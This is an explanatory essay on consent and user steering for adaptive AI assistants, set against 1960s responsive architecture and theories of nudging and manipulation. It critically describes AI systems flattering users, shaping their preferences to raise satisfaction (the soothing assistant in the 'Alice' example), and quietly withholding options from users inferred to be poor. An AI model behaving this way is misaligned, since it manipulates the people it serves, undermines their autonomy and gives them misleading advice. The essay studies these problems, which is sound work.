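# Can Users Consent to or Steer AI Assistants That Change What They Want?

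## Adaptive assistants, changing preferences, and the question of consent

An adaptive assistant is an AI assistant that changes how it behaves towards a user based on what it has learned about them. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both do this by following standing instructions, carrying details over from earlier conversations and fitting their answers to the user. Someone who takes advice from an assistant every day may also come to want different things than they did at the start. They then judge the assistant, renew its permissions and give it the next instruction with those changed preferences.

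Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the difficulty through Alice, a user with health problems. She asks her assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Should the assistant obey the earlier Alice or the present one?

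In a second version of the story, the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns to soothe her worries about her health and support her bad eating habits, because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice now eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. "Final Alice", as Carroll and colleagues call her, endorses what the assistant did, though "Initial Alice" might have found it horrifying.

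In the first version, nothing suggests that the assistant has influenced Alice. She gave an order and then reversed it, but a lapse of will and a considered change of mind can produce the same typed request. In the second version, the assistant has removed the worry that was the reason for her original order. Both problems can also occur together. After months of soothing, Alice's request for fast food may be partly the result of the assistant's influence, even though it looks to the assistant like her free decision.

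Two questions follow. Could Alice have permitted this influence beforehand? That is a question about consent, an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them, as a patient permits a surgeon to operate. And could she have corrected the influence along the way? That is a question about steering, which here means the user changing or stopping the assistant's influence while it is in use. (Researchers often use the word the other way round, for what a system does to its users.)

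In the second version, both fail. Nobody told Alice what the assistant would do, and initial Alice would probably have refused. Final Alice may have every setting she needs but no wish to change any of them. A user can also have one without the other. Alice might knowingly sign up for a strict diet programme that she cannot switch off halfway. Or she might find and delete a stored note about her Friday burgers, without ever having agreed to anything. Even a sound agreement at the start does not fully settle the question of consent because, as *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out, a person can use their autonomy to authorise a system that later shapes their choices.

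### Four ways an assistant adapts

How much Alice could permit or correct depends first on what she can see. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as an AI system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. That information reaches the assistant by several routes, some much more visible than others.

Written instructions are the most straightforward way for users to steer an assistant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes a text field where users write what they want the assistant to consider, up to 1,500 characters on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others. ChatGPT immediately applies the text to all chats, and users can edit or delete it at any time. Alice's instruction to refuse unhealthy food would go in this field. She can see everything written there, but not how much weight the model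 gives it relative to what else it has learned about her.

Users can see part of what an assistant remembers about them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a personalised reply. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the sources may not show every factor behind a reply. A saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, and the "Don't mention this again" option makes future references less frequent but does not delete the original source.

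Claude's version is easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers by topic, and that the user can open, rewrite or delete each entry. Claude does not store health matters unless the user opts in, so by default Alice's medical worries would stay out of its memory. But even a complete list shows only what an assistant has stored. Alice could read an entry about her cholesterol worries without learning that the assistant had started playing them down.

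An assistant can also adapt without storing anything, by inferring a user's background from nuances in the prompts and changing its answers accordingly. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls this implicit personalisation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for the mechanism inside an open-source chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and could read from it an estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When they changed the estimate, the chatbot's answers changed too. Asked about travel to Hawaii, it at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

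A user who received that answer would have no reason to suspect anything. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays the hidden estimate and lets the user change it, but such tools have been slow to reach the public. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed interfaces to the internals of AI models and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users. Turning memory off would not help much either, because the inference needs only the words of the current chat.

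The last route is training on user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. In April 2025 it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The small group of users who tried the resulting update before release seemed to like it. But the update was noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of good advice, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of release. OpenAI's statement at the time, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

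Akbulut and colleagues define personalisation as happening during use, with a model that wasn't trained on the particular user's information, so their definition excludes feedback training. Feedback training still belongs with the other routes because it also changes the assistant in response to what users appear to want, though it does so for everyone at once. If Alice gives a soothing reply a thumbs-up, she may help make the assistant more soothing towards strangers, and their ratings may do the same to her. She can't see these effects when she rates a reply. OpenAI lets her withhold her own chats from training, but this doesn't undo the effect of other people's ratings on the model.

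### Preferences, choices and second-order preferences

The evidence each of these routes gives the assistant about what the user wants is less direct than it looks. A preference is a person's ranking of some options over others, while a choice is what the person actually does. Economists often infer preferences from choices, under the name "revealed preference", but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains why this inference is shaky. One reason is that people choose with limited time and knowledge. The paper also cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without some added assumption about what counts as rational, behaviour cannot reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it. For example, Alice's fast-food order is equally consistent with her ranking burgers first and with her ranking salad first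 but giving in to temptation.

The assistant could ask her, but people do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, recall the classic experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the odds were identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference itself influences how that preference forms.

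People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, including how those may change. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who harbour racist instincts and wish they did not. Alice's first instruction is best read as a second-order preference, since she expected to want fast food at some point and asked the assistant to work against that want. She might also care about how her preferences are changed. Perhaps she would not mind losing her fear of fatty food through a long talk with her doctor, but would mind very much if she lost it because a machine had learned that reassurance was the quickest way to please her.

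Franklin and colleagues hold that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary preference. If Alice made her resolution in a passing mood after a bad check-up, and food is one of the steady pleasures of her life, the assistant has less reason to follow her earlier instruction than it first seems.

### How tracking turns into shaping

Preference-tracking adjusts the assistant to fit what the user wants, while preference-shaping changes what the user wants, whether or not anyone intended it. Shaping also differs from pushing someone towards a single decision. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Allouah et al., 2026) makes this distinction for advertising inside AI answers. An assistant that talks a user into one pair of running shoes has affected one purchase. If it favours the same brand for a year, it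 may change what the user looks for in a shoe.

Companies usually describe their products as tracking what users want. *The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) gives an example that shows how hard it is to do only that. Suppose Netflix wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction, and so recommends nothing else. She can choose only from what she is shown, so she watches science fiction, and Netflix counts each film as further evidence for its guess.

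So far, only her choices may have changed, and she may really want to watch a comedy. But preference and behaviour cause each other, as Franklin and colleagues stress, and people often acquire a taste for what they have been doing. After a winter of watching space films, she may actually prefer them, which would make the service's mistaken guess correct. Ontañón and Zhu also describe the opposite case, in which the service correctly guesses that she likes science fiction but shows her so much of it that she wants documentaries instead, making its guess wrong.

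A system merely tracks a user's preferences only as long as its responses don't change them. Once they do, the system is helping to produce the preferences it measures, which can happen without anyone at the company intending it. This influence is hard to detect from a viewing history, because the same list of films can result whether the service discovered a taste or created it. Telling the difference requires a baseline estimate of how the viewer's preferences would have developed without the service. The same problem arises when an assistant suggests burgers on Friday because Alice ordered them last Friday, but the assistant can also tell her why burgers are fine.

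### Influence and satisfaction

Forbidding assistants from ever changing what their users want would hold them to a standard that hardly any human relationship meets. Teachers try to make their pupils care about new things, and friends pass on tastes without trying. Kanwal and Tran trace deliberate influence on preferences back to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should shape desire through habit, and they note that public health services try to change people's wish to smoke. In their view, such influence is not bad in itself, and it is unavoidable because any design makes some actions easier than others. Carroll and colleagues add that beneficial influence may be the main reason for having educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Alice asked for help in becoming healthier, and a ban on influence would forbid an assistant from bringing her round to enjoying vegetables, even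 though that would have served her well.

Influence can be normal and still be harmful. If a friend talked Alice out of seeing her doctor, for example, most people would blame the friend.

One could judge the assistant by the outcome and say it did well if the user is satisfied in the end. This view has some merit, because it treats people as the judges of their own lives and avoids overruling final Alice on the basis of opinions she no longer holds. Initial Alice's horror also proves little by itself, since such reactions can be mistaken. A young man brought up to despise his neighbours might be horrified to learn that he will one day count them as friends.

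But an assistant can also raise satisfaction by changing the standard a user judges by. In the second version of the story, it did this to Alice, and her health got no better. Kanwal and Tran make the general point that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

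Suppose instead that Alice had talked to her doctor, thought about how many years she might lose, and decided that the burgers were worth it. She would eat the same food with the same contentment, and initial Alice might have disliked that outcome just as much, but fewer people would think that anyone had wronged her. The difference is how she came to want the burgers, and so perhaps whether the desire is her own. This matters for autonomy, which means governing one's life by motives that are one's own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive one's own, including whether its history matters or only what the person now thinks of it.

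## Buildings that respond to their occupants, and the objections to them

Architects and engineers were already arguing about a version of Alice's problem in the 1960s. They had begun to plan responsive architecture, meaning buildings that sense their occupants or surroundings and change in response. Many of their ideas came from cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves through feedback. Most of the proposals were never built, but their designers saw early that such a building might change the people living in it, and they disagreed about whether this was a danger or the goal.

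### Brodey's soft architecture

The psychiatrist Warren Brodey began *Soft Architecture* (1967) by criticizing ordinary machines and buildings. He thought that to get cheap mechanical power, people had limited themselves to the few movements that machines can register. For example, all drivers must turn the steering wheel in the prescribed way, however big or tired they are.

Brodey's main example was the schoolroom. Its thermostat is set for an ideal child, it may have no windows, and its builders wanted it to be cheap to run and to last for generations. A particular child's differences have no effect within the range of conditions the room allows, though nobody at the school decides that they don't matter. Children therefore come to believe that learning means ignoring those differences. Brodey thought the room made teachers stupid in the same way.

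He wanted a room that would learn each child's style and help the child develop it. To show how far off this was, he ranked environments on a scale adapted from "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a founding paper of cybernetics by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. A schoolroom whose walls deaden all sound is only passively intelligent. An active room would tell noise from speech and let the speech through. A greenhouse with feedback goes further, because it measures plant growth and adjusts the heat and light to suit. A predictive system also extrapolates, as a cat does when it runs to where the mouse will be.

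Brodey ranked complex environments higher still. Their parts depend on one another so closely that separating them would destroy the whole. He distinguished these from complicated ones, such as the Apollo spacecraft or a friend's luxury car, whose gadgets interfered with one another so badly that the lights of an approaching car locked its doors. A complex environment is self-organising if it stays stable by continually breaking down and rebuilding itself. Brodey called it evolutionary if it could also develop a new purpose out of what used to be noise to it. He admitted that nobody knew how to build one.

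As a first step, he proposed an experiment. Researchers would put a man in a room where a computer controlled the air flow, temperature, sound, floor vibration and the strength and colour of the light. Instruments would record his heart rate, brain waves, body heat and movements, and the computer would use all these signals to adjust every feature of the room. For example, if his heart sped up, the room would turn redder, which might make his heart beat faster and so turn the room redder again.

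Brodey gave no figures for this loop, but invented ones show how it could behave. Suppose each extra heartbeat per minute makes the room one shade redder, and each shade adds half a beat. Some bad news raises the man's pulse by 10 beats and keeps it raised. The redder room adds 5 beats, those 5 redden the room further and add another 2.5, and so on, until his pulse settles at 20 above normal. In general, a lasting disturbance of size *d* grows to *d*/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the fraction of each change that the loop feeds back. If *g* is 1 or more, the pulse keeps climbing until the man's body or the lamps reach their limit. An ordinary thermostat, by contrast, cuts the heating when the room gets too warm, which returns the room to a temperature that somebody chose.

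Brodey did not want the loop to run out of control. The researchers would ask the man to look for patterns in it, perhaps a rhythm like a jazz band's, and would help him repeat them by adjusting the system's sensitivity and response speed. If the man learned to hold the room steady and the program learned to join in, the researchers would have begun to study self-organisation. Brodey observed that by then one could no longer tell man from machine in traditional terms.

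Brodey posed the general problem as a question he said architecture students often asked: how do you design a house that will grow to meet "the changes in the family that the house itself will produce"? An architect normally starts from what a family needs. But if a house brings parents and children together in the kitchen every evening, they may come to want a bigger kitchen. A house that then enlarges the kitchen is meeting a need it helped to create. Brodey offered no solution and said that no one yet had one.

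### What Negroponte's house would have to know

Nicholas Negroponte, who led the Architecture Machine Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared Brodey's interest in intelligent environments but thought his examples were hackneyed. In *Soft Architecture Machines*, Negroponte (1975) wrote "I only hope so" in response to Brodey's promise that the reddening room would give its occupant a profound experience "without brain damage".

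Negroponte first distinguished three words that architects were using loosely. A *flexible* space serves several activities because it is designed for none in particular, like a school "cafetorium" that is both canteen and assembly hall. A *manipulative* space can fit each activity closely, but only because its occupants decide to change it, by drawing a curtain or moving a wall. A *responsive* space starts some of the changes itself, based on a computation, so it may act before its occupants have decided anything.

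Writers on the subject usually explained responsiveness by comparing it to a thermostat, but Negroponte preferred the elevator. He asked his readers to imagine one without buttons, running on a timetable based on a study of the building's traffic. It would serve most people tolerably well until the traffic changed, for example because a restaurant opened on the top floor. An elevator with buttons needs no timetable because it can answer actual calls, but it would still stop for people when it was too full to let them in. More sophisticated elevators therefore weigh their passengers and skip further calls above a certain load. If one passenger was getting out of a full elevator at the fifth floor, where two people were waiting, a very sophisticated elevator would notice that only one of them could get in and ask them to decide which. Negroponte also imagined courteous and humorous elevators,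 and one that tried to befriend influential passengers by giving them better service.

A thermostat can't develop in this way, he argued, because it can't revise its own criteria and takes no account of its own responses. To show what was missing, he gave a house three successively harder goals. The first is to keep the temperature at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and the humidity at 50 percent. This takes only two sensors and two numbers, but a person has to change the numbers if someone falls ill or sits in a draught. The second is to keep the house "comfortable". The house must now work out which conditions matter at the moment, since people sometimes want it much cooler and at other times hardly notice the temperature.

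The third goal is to support the "good life", as each occupant defines it. By this Negroponte meant an individual mixture of activities and moods, and he borrowed a list of them that runs from sleeping and eating to envy and greed. Two people in the same house will want different mixtures, so the house must be able to tell them apart and have a good deal of information about each. For this it needs a "you-sensor", a term Negroponte borrowed from the British cybernetician Gordon Pask.

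A house would need more than a detailed file on each occupant. Negroponte said that his would need a model of him, a model of his model of it, and a model of his model of its model of him. Each model has a use. If a woman opens a window on a cold evening, the first model might show that she likes fresh air. The second might show that she expects the heating to switch off when a window opens, and so isn't trying to waste fuel. The third might show that she thinks the house has wrongly classed her as someone who is always cold, and is opening the window to correct it. In that case, the house should revise its model of her rather than turn up the radiator.

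Negroponte was not sure that people would want buildings that respond to them. He thought it was easy to argue for responsive traffic systems, but that the case for a responsive living room depended on very personal questions about how one wants to live. He wrote that the right comparison for such a house was a new member of the family, an idea he called "absurd, repugnant, perhaps wicked" before recommending that people take it seriously.

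### Who sets the goal

A new member of the family would have its own aims, and Negroponte accepted that a responsive house must have purposes and intentions. Usman Haque's *The Architectural Relevance of Gordon Pask* (2007) opens with a remark that explains why this might be unwelcome. It contrasts the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which had a goal "for" because people used them for something, with a thermostat, which has a goal "of" its own. The speaker might begin to object to machines like the thermostat "because they might compete with me". Someone else may also have chosen the machine's goal. In *Writing*, an annotated list of his publications, Haque says of the technologies in modern cities that some group of people with their own view of the world decided what each system should strive for.

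Project Argus, an installation at Yale University in April 1968, is an extreme case because the people choosing the goals were in the building, working the controls. An essay in e-flux describes the two-storey structure of fluorescent tubes and mirror-like plastic film, which the architects Charles Moore and Felix Drury designed with Kent Bloomer. An artists' collective called Pulsa programmed its changing light and sound by computer. Two Pulsa members, Paul Fuge and Bill Crosby, sat at a control panel high above the visitors.

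According to the *Yale Daily News*, Fuge lowered the sound slightly, and a group of visitors acted out a small play in an alcove. Then he raised the pitch and the volume. The reporters had felt the earlier sound in the solar plexus, but they felt the new whine in the throat. People tensed and stopped humming, laughing and acting. One said, "I've got to go," and all but a few left. The two men kept adjusting the lights and sounds. "Watch what they do now," said one of the artists. A visitor told the paper that the installation could be dangerous in the wrong hands, "like the ultimate weapon".

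One newspaper's account of one evening isn't enough to show that the pitch drove people out, since some of them may have been leaving anyway. Either way, the arrangement was one-sided, because Fuge could see the visitors' reactions and adjust the room, while the visitors felt the effects without necessarily knowing that anyone was trying things out on them. The visitors could at least leave, which is a less useful remedy for people in their own homes.

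The e-flux essay also quotes George Litwin, a Harvard Business School professor who helped set up a company to build multimedia environments. Litwin said that "we can begin to have some control over the environmental influences on our behavior". His "we" might mean the people in the room or the people at the control panel, and the objection depends on which group he meant.

Pask's answer was to replace control with conversation. In an introduction for Negroponte's book, he defined intelligence as a property that an outside observer ascribes to a conversation that shows understanding. On this definition, a room could not be intelligent by itself, however many sensors it had. Pask also included the designer in the exchange. His 1969 essay *The Architectural Relevance of Cybernetics* proposed to "turn the design paradigm in upon itself" and apply it to the interaction between designers and the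 systems they design.

Haque develops this into an argument about who should be in charge of a building. With Hugh Dubberly and Paul Pangaro, he pointed out that reacting to an input differs from conversing, and that even systems with feedback can be rigid. Haque (2005) describes buildings ranging from those with a thermostat to those whose walls change colour, texture and layout in a circular "conversation" with the people inside. In these conversational buildings, the architect no longer has priority, the design is never finished, and the inhabitants become the real designers.

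If so, the occupants can renegotiate the building's goals as well as its settings. Someone who keeps turning the heating down may discover, after some back and forth with the system, that she is bothered by stale air rather than the temperature. A thermostat can only regulate temperature, but a conversational system could change its goal to fresh air.

This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to decide what the conversation can be about. A house without an air sensor can't have fresh air as a goal, and a landlord may have kept the right to set some goals himself. The idea has also rarely been tested in ordinary homes. Temizel's (2022) thesis on the architects who have followed Pask describes their work as a niche research tradition.

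### Surveillance

Brodey's essay enraged the architectural historian Sibyl Moholy-Nagy. According to Evgeny Morozov's online archive of Brodey's work, she compared his "intelligent systems" to the Gestapo and the CIA. The comparison is extreme, but Brodey had proposed a room that takes its occupant's pulse and reads his brain waves, and secret police also collect intimate information about people in order to act on them. Yet Moholy-Nagy insisted on the importance of designed environments and the central role of the architect, according to Places Journal's *Future Archive*. Architects also influence how people move when they put up ordinary walls, but those walls don't gather information about the people inside.

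Negroponte's group built something closer to what she feared. For a master's thesis in 1973, Mark Lavin worked on GREET, a doorway meant to recognise people walking through it by their height, weight, stride, foot size and profile. It used 280 photocells to detect the profile. The doorway had to work without any deliberate act because, as Negroponte explained, if people have to speak or touch the doorknob, one might as well give them a key. But a key lets people choose whether to identify themselves, and GREET did not give them that choice. Negroponte conceded that "door-tapping and jamb-snooping" could do serious damage to privacy.

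In *The Three Little Pigs Revisited*, Avery Johnson (1971) tried to remove surveillance from responsive buildings. Johnson had worked with Brodey, but he dismissed the idea of a "Big Brother Robot" that watches every change in a person's heart rate and breathing, a description that fits Brodey's room. He wanted "courteous" environments, and one of his rules, set in capital letters, forbade taking any measurements of the occupants. A control system could measure only what it controlled. A movable wall, for instance, would measure its own position, and if someone leaned on it, it would respond to being pushed out of place.

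The rule would keep the wall from measuring anyone's pulse, but a complete record of when and how hard people pushed the walls would still reveal much of what went on in the room. Johnson also seems to break his own rule when he promises lighting that responds to the difference between a person's mood and the mood the system predicted. Negroponte asked how the system was supposed to recognise a mood, and it is hard to see how it could without observing the person.

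A house might collect information about its occupants only to run the heating, but the firms that sell household devices have other uses for it. e-flux's *Honeywell, I'm Home* quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article's claim that connected products and the data they generate are bringing in "a new era of competition". The occupant then has to consider what the company wants from the house as well as what the house does.

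### Comfort and complacency

A house could keep every measurement private, pursue exactly the goal its occupant chose, and still be bad for her. Negroponte made this point about a sofa that adjusts itself to the body and, at 10:30 p.m., starts playing soporific music and giving off smells. He objected that the sofa would breed "a complacency hitherto unseen", that it has no you-sensor, and that it ignores context, so it would put someone to sleep who had a train to catch.

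Negroponte didn't explain how the complacency would come about, but an explanation is easy to reconstruct. Someone with an ordinary sofa notices that she is uncomfortable, asks herself what would help, and tries it. She might conclude that she isn't tired and would rather go out. If the sofa always adjusts before she notices any discomfort, she has no reason to ask, and over time she may get worse at knowing what she wants. He offered no evidence that this happens, and it may not, since she could spend the attention she saves on things that matter more to her.

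Pask had already built Musicolour, a light show that accompanied live musicians and did not make things too easy for them. *Questions for Conversation Theory In One Hour* (Pangaro, 2017) explains that its lights at first flashed in direct response to the performer's playing. If the performer stayed in the same range of pitch for more than about 10 or 15 seconds, Musicolour would "get bored", responding less to that range and more to higher or lower notes. The performer would notice and change his playing to bring the lights back.

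Pask's typing trainer, SAKI, also kept its users from settling into a routine. *Conversation and Design* (2023) describes how the typist's performance and the machine's goals combined to produce new and unexpected exercises. It calls the training vastly more effective than earlier methods.

These machines show that a system can adapt to people and still require effort from them, but such a system may also change what they want. A musician who spends his evenings trying to keep Musicolour responsive may come to like restless music, and Pask, not the musician, decided that the lights should fade after 10 or 15 seconds of repetition. The musician has some protection because he can see the lights fade and tell what the machine is rewarding. A typist learning on SAKI has a further advantage because she came to learn to type, and anyone can check whether she now types faster.

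### A loop with no outside standard

Much of what people want from a home can't be measured the way typing speed can. The sensors in Brodey's greenhouse measure growth, which the grower has chosen as the goal. Negroponte remarked that a greenhouse's automatic roof opens and closes for the comfort of the flowers "as determined by us". But a family in a responsive house has no outsider to set the goal. The house adjusts to what the family seems to want, the family changes in response, and the house then adjusts to what the changed family seems to want.

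This objection would still apply even if the family chose every goal, nobody collected any data and everyone stayed alert. It is the student's question again. One could judge whether the house has served the family well by the preferences they had when they moved in, but then every change in those preferences would count against the house, including changes that come from having children or growing old. Or one could judge by their present preferences, which the house helped to form. If living there has made them love staying in, they will approve of a house that makes staying in pleasant.

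Johnson's courteous environment would face the same difficulty, since he hoped it would explore people "for our responses of approval or delight". Approval is a natural signal for a house to use, but the house may have changed what the family approves of. The red room raises the same problem on a smaller scale, though a doctor could at least say that a pulse was too fast.

The planner Constantinos Doxiadis wrote that cities would go on changing, but that people need a room with constant dimensions and "a home that gives us a feeling of permanency". Johnson, who quotes him in order to attack him, was horrified by the lack of playfulness. Neither man mentioned that a constant room also helps people notice their own changes. If a woman's old study begins to feel cramped, she can be fairly sure that the change is in her.

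### What rigid buildings do to people

Brodey argued in defence that ordinary buildings train people too. A baby learns how to move from its mattress, which makes some movements easy and resists others. The rooms of a house limit what people can do in them, an employee's tools and workspace train the employee, and a car trains its driver. People overlook this influence because it is everywhere. Johnson similarly complained that cars give people fat bellies instead of strong legs.

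The occupants didn't consent to most of this. A baby doesn't choose its mattress, and Brodey's pupils never agreed to a room that ignored their differences. Adults often have no say either, even when the architects mean well. In 1967, Yale students began designing and building a community centre for New Zion, a poor community in Kentucky, as part of a programme that Moore had helped to launch. According to the e-flux essay, students later asked in a broadsheet whether anyone had found out what the residents wanted, and said they didn't think so.

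Rigid buildings also influence people, so it is unreasonable to reject responsive ones merely because they do. In Brodey's plan for a classroom, a computer would learn to recognise a bored child and change the lighting or the lesson, but only once the teacher and the student "decided that this was their wish". This would give pupils more say than they usually have, since schools install devices such as thermostats without asking their permission.

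A rigid room keeps pushing everyone in the same direction, so if it is cold, pupils can compare notes, complain together, and bring a sweater the next day. If a room treats each pupil differently and changes when they resist, they will have more trouble working out what it is doing to them. Project Argus shows the worst of this, since the person making the changes was also watching how people reacted. People don't consent to ordinary buildings either, but that is a reason to ask them more often what they want from buildings, and it doesn't entitle anyone to install a more powerful influence without asking.

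People can also have a room that they change themselves, rather than one that never changes or one that changes them unasked. Negroponte's manipulative room, with its curtains and movable walls, needs no sensors and changes only when its occupants act. Johnson, too, wanted people to take part in changing their surroundings, although he recognised that most citizens don't want to redesign the city and that a hospital patient doesn't want to be his own surgeon. But leaving everything to the occupants takes effort. Brodey had noticed this in the classroom, where the teacher who tries to respect every child's differences often gets tired.

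## How a software assistant differs from a building

Brodey's teacher got tired because fitting a lesson to every child is hard work. An AI assistant can fit its answers to millions of users at little extra cost for each. Casinos and supermarkets also steer people on purpose, and some offices are now full of sensors, so an assistant's influence may be less new than this scale makes it seem. If some building already has a property, an assistant with more of it differs only in degree. A difference in kind would require a property that no building could have, however much equipment its owner installed.

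For each property, consent depends on whether people can know what they are agreeing to, and steering depends on whether they can notice the influence and correct it.

### Nudges and hypernudges

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) gives the standard account of how an arrangement can steer people without forcing them. It imagines Carolyn, who runs a city's school cafeterias and finds that rearranging the food can raise or lower the consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. Thaler and Sunstein call her a choice architect, someone who organises the context in which other people decide. A nudge is any feature of that context that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option.

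Thaler and Sunstein argue that neither a cafeteria nor a building can be neutral. An architect has to put the bathrooms somewhere, and where they go affects which colleagues run into each other. In their cafeteria example, Carolyn might try to arrange the food so that the children pick what they would have chosen "on their own", but her experiments show that their choices depend on the arrangement. An assistant asked about dinner has the same problem, because it must mention some option first.

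Because some influence is unavoidable, Thaler and Sunstein want choice architects to use it to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". This test works well enough for a child's lunch today. But putting fruit where the child is likely to pick it, for years, may also change what the child likes, and the child's approval would then be as weak as evidence as final Alice's.

Critics of nudging accept that every cafeteria has a layout. They object when a cafeteria chooses its layout to influence people who aren't thinking, instead of giving them reasons. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) summarises the complaint as one of disrespect for people's ability to make reasoned decisions about their own affairs. A choice architect can sometimes avoid setting a default. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) describes how Illinois requires drivers renewing their licence to say whether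 they want to be organ donors. About 60 percent sign up, compared with a national average of 38 percent.

Telling people about an influence doesn't always free them from it. Thaler once taught in a room whose doors had large handles that looked made for pulling, although people had to push the doors to leave. He pointed this out to the class, and most students who left early after that still pulled. They discovered their mistake immediately, but a user whom an assistant has nudged towards an opinion gets no such signal.

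Yeung's "hypernudge" is a nudge that software uses data to keep adjusting to each person. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either, but the hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while Maps responds to a missed turn by working out a new route. Such a system adjusts a person's options in response to their behavior and to trends across the whole population. It also sends data back to its designers, who may reuse it for other purposes.

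The "easy and cheap to avoid" test applies to one nudge at a time. Each suggestion in a hypernudge may be no stronger than a road sign and take almost no effort to decline, but declining dozens a week, each adjusted after the last refusal, takes persistent attention. That flexibility is plainly useful to an ambulance driver, and Maps is a mild case because the driver picks the destination and knows when she has arrived. But people ask assistants to help them decide where to go in the first place.

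### Who else can see it

A person thinking of renting a flat can ask the neighbours what it is like to live there. Their answers will be roughly true for her too, because the tenants share the same thin walls and slow lift. If she asks another user about an assistant, she learns less about what she would be agreeing to, because the assistant may treat her differently. For the same reason, it is harder for users to compare their experiences later than it is for pupils in a cold classroom.

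Buildings can also adapt to individual people. *Adaptive Architecture* (Urquhart, Schnädelbach and Jäger, 2018), a study of the law on buildings that respond to their occupants, describes an office called the Edge, where about 2,500 workers share about 1,250 desks. An app tracks each worker's schedule, arrival and preferred light level, and the company uses this information to assign desks and adjust rooms. The difference in personalisation between assistants and buildings is therefore one of degree.

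Bystanders can usually see more of what a building does than of what a software assistant does, since a bystander to a chat sees only someone looking at a phone. Urquhart and colleagues describe ExoBuilding, an experimental room with a fabric shell that grows when its occupant breathes in and shrinks when they breathe out. According to SCL's *Smart Cities*, a belt around the abdomen measures the breathing. Speakers play the occupant's heartbeat, so anyone who walks in learns something about the occupant's body. That is bad for privacy, but a visitor could also see what the room was doing and ask about it.

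Unlike a room, an assistant can leave a transcript that Alice could show her sister. But the transcript would include only the answers Alice received. If a chatbot left out direct flights because it inferred that the user was poor, her sister could discover this only by seeing what it told someone else.

Some influences in buildings are hidden too. Jäger and colleagues designed a system that used live data from an occupant's body to influence their breathing rate without their knowledge or control. In a supermarket, customers can see that the milk is at the back, but the shop doesn't tell them why, and many walk past the biscuits for years without wondering. Still, a journalist can visit the shop once and explain the layout to everyone who uses it. Nobody can do that for an assistant by reading one person's chats, although researchers can run the same question through many test accounts.

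### Hidden influence and manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most influential account of manipulation by software, defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, because people usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them.

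On this account, placing food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, but a nutrition label is not. Susser and colleagues argue that software suits manipulators because data reveal each person's weaknesses, an interface can adapt to exploit them, and people stop noticing devices they use often. But people also stop noticing hallways they use often, and Susser and colleagues expect online manipulation to spread to physical spaces with connected sensors.

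They also hold that manipulation harms people even when it serves those people's own goals. In their example, a bad habit that someone has fought all his life suddenly disappears. He would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Alice would be in the same position if she found one day that she had stopped worrying about her heart, though she would have less reason to be happy.

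The soothing assistant fits their definition poorly, however, because its developers trained it to satisfy Alice and may never have intended to change her attitude to health. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk objects to the definition for a different reason, denying that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrows an example of a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. His behavior seems manipulative even though she can see exactly what he is doing.

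Klenk proposes that manipulation is "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later explained the idea as indifference, because readers had pictured manipulators as lazy. On this account, a manipulator chooses how to influence someone for some purpose other than revealing reasons to them. This fits Alice's case better. Training favoured soothing replies because they satisfied her, whether or not they helped her see what was true about her health. Klenk's account would also cover a casino that made no secret of its methods.

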